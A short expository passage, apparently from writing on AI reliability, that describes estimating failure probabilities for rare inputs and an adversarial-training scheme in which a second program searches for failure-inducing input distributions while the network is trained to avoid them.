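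Estimating the probability of failure directly would help with inputs that are rare. For inputs an adversary might choose, *Competing with sampling* proposes training a second program to find input distributions that make failures as common as possible, while training the network to avoid those failures. Better estimates would help because they could guide the search even when failure probabilities are too small to measure by sampling. The result would still depend on how well the search worked and whether the estimator had missed any structure.
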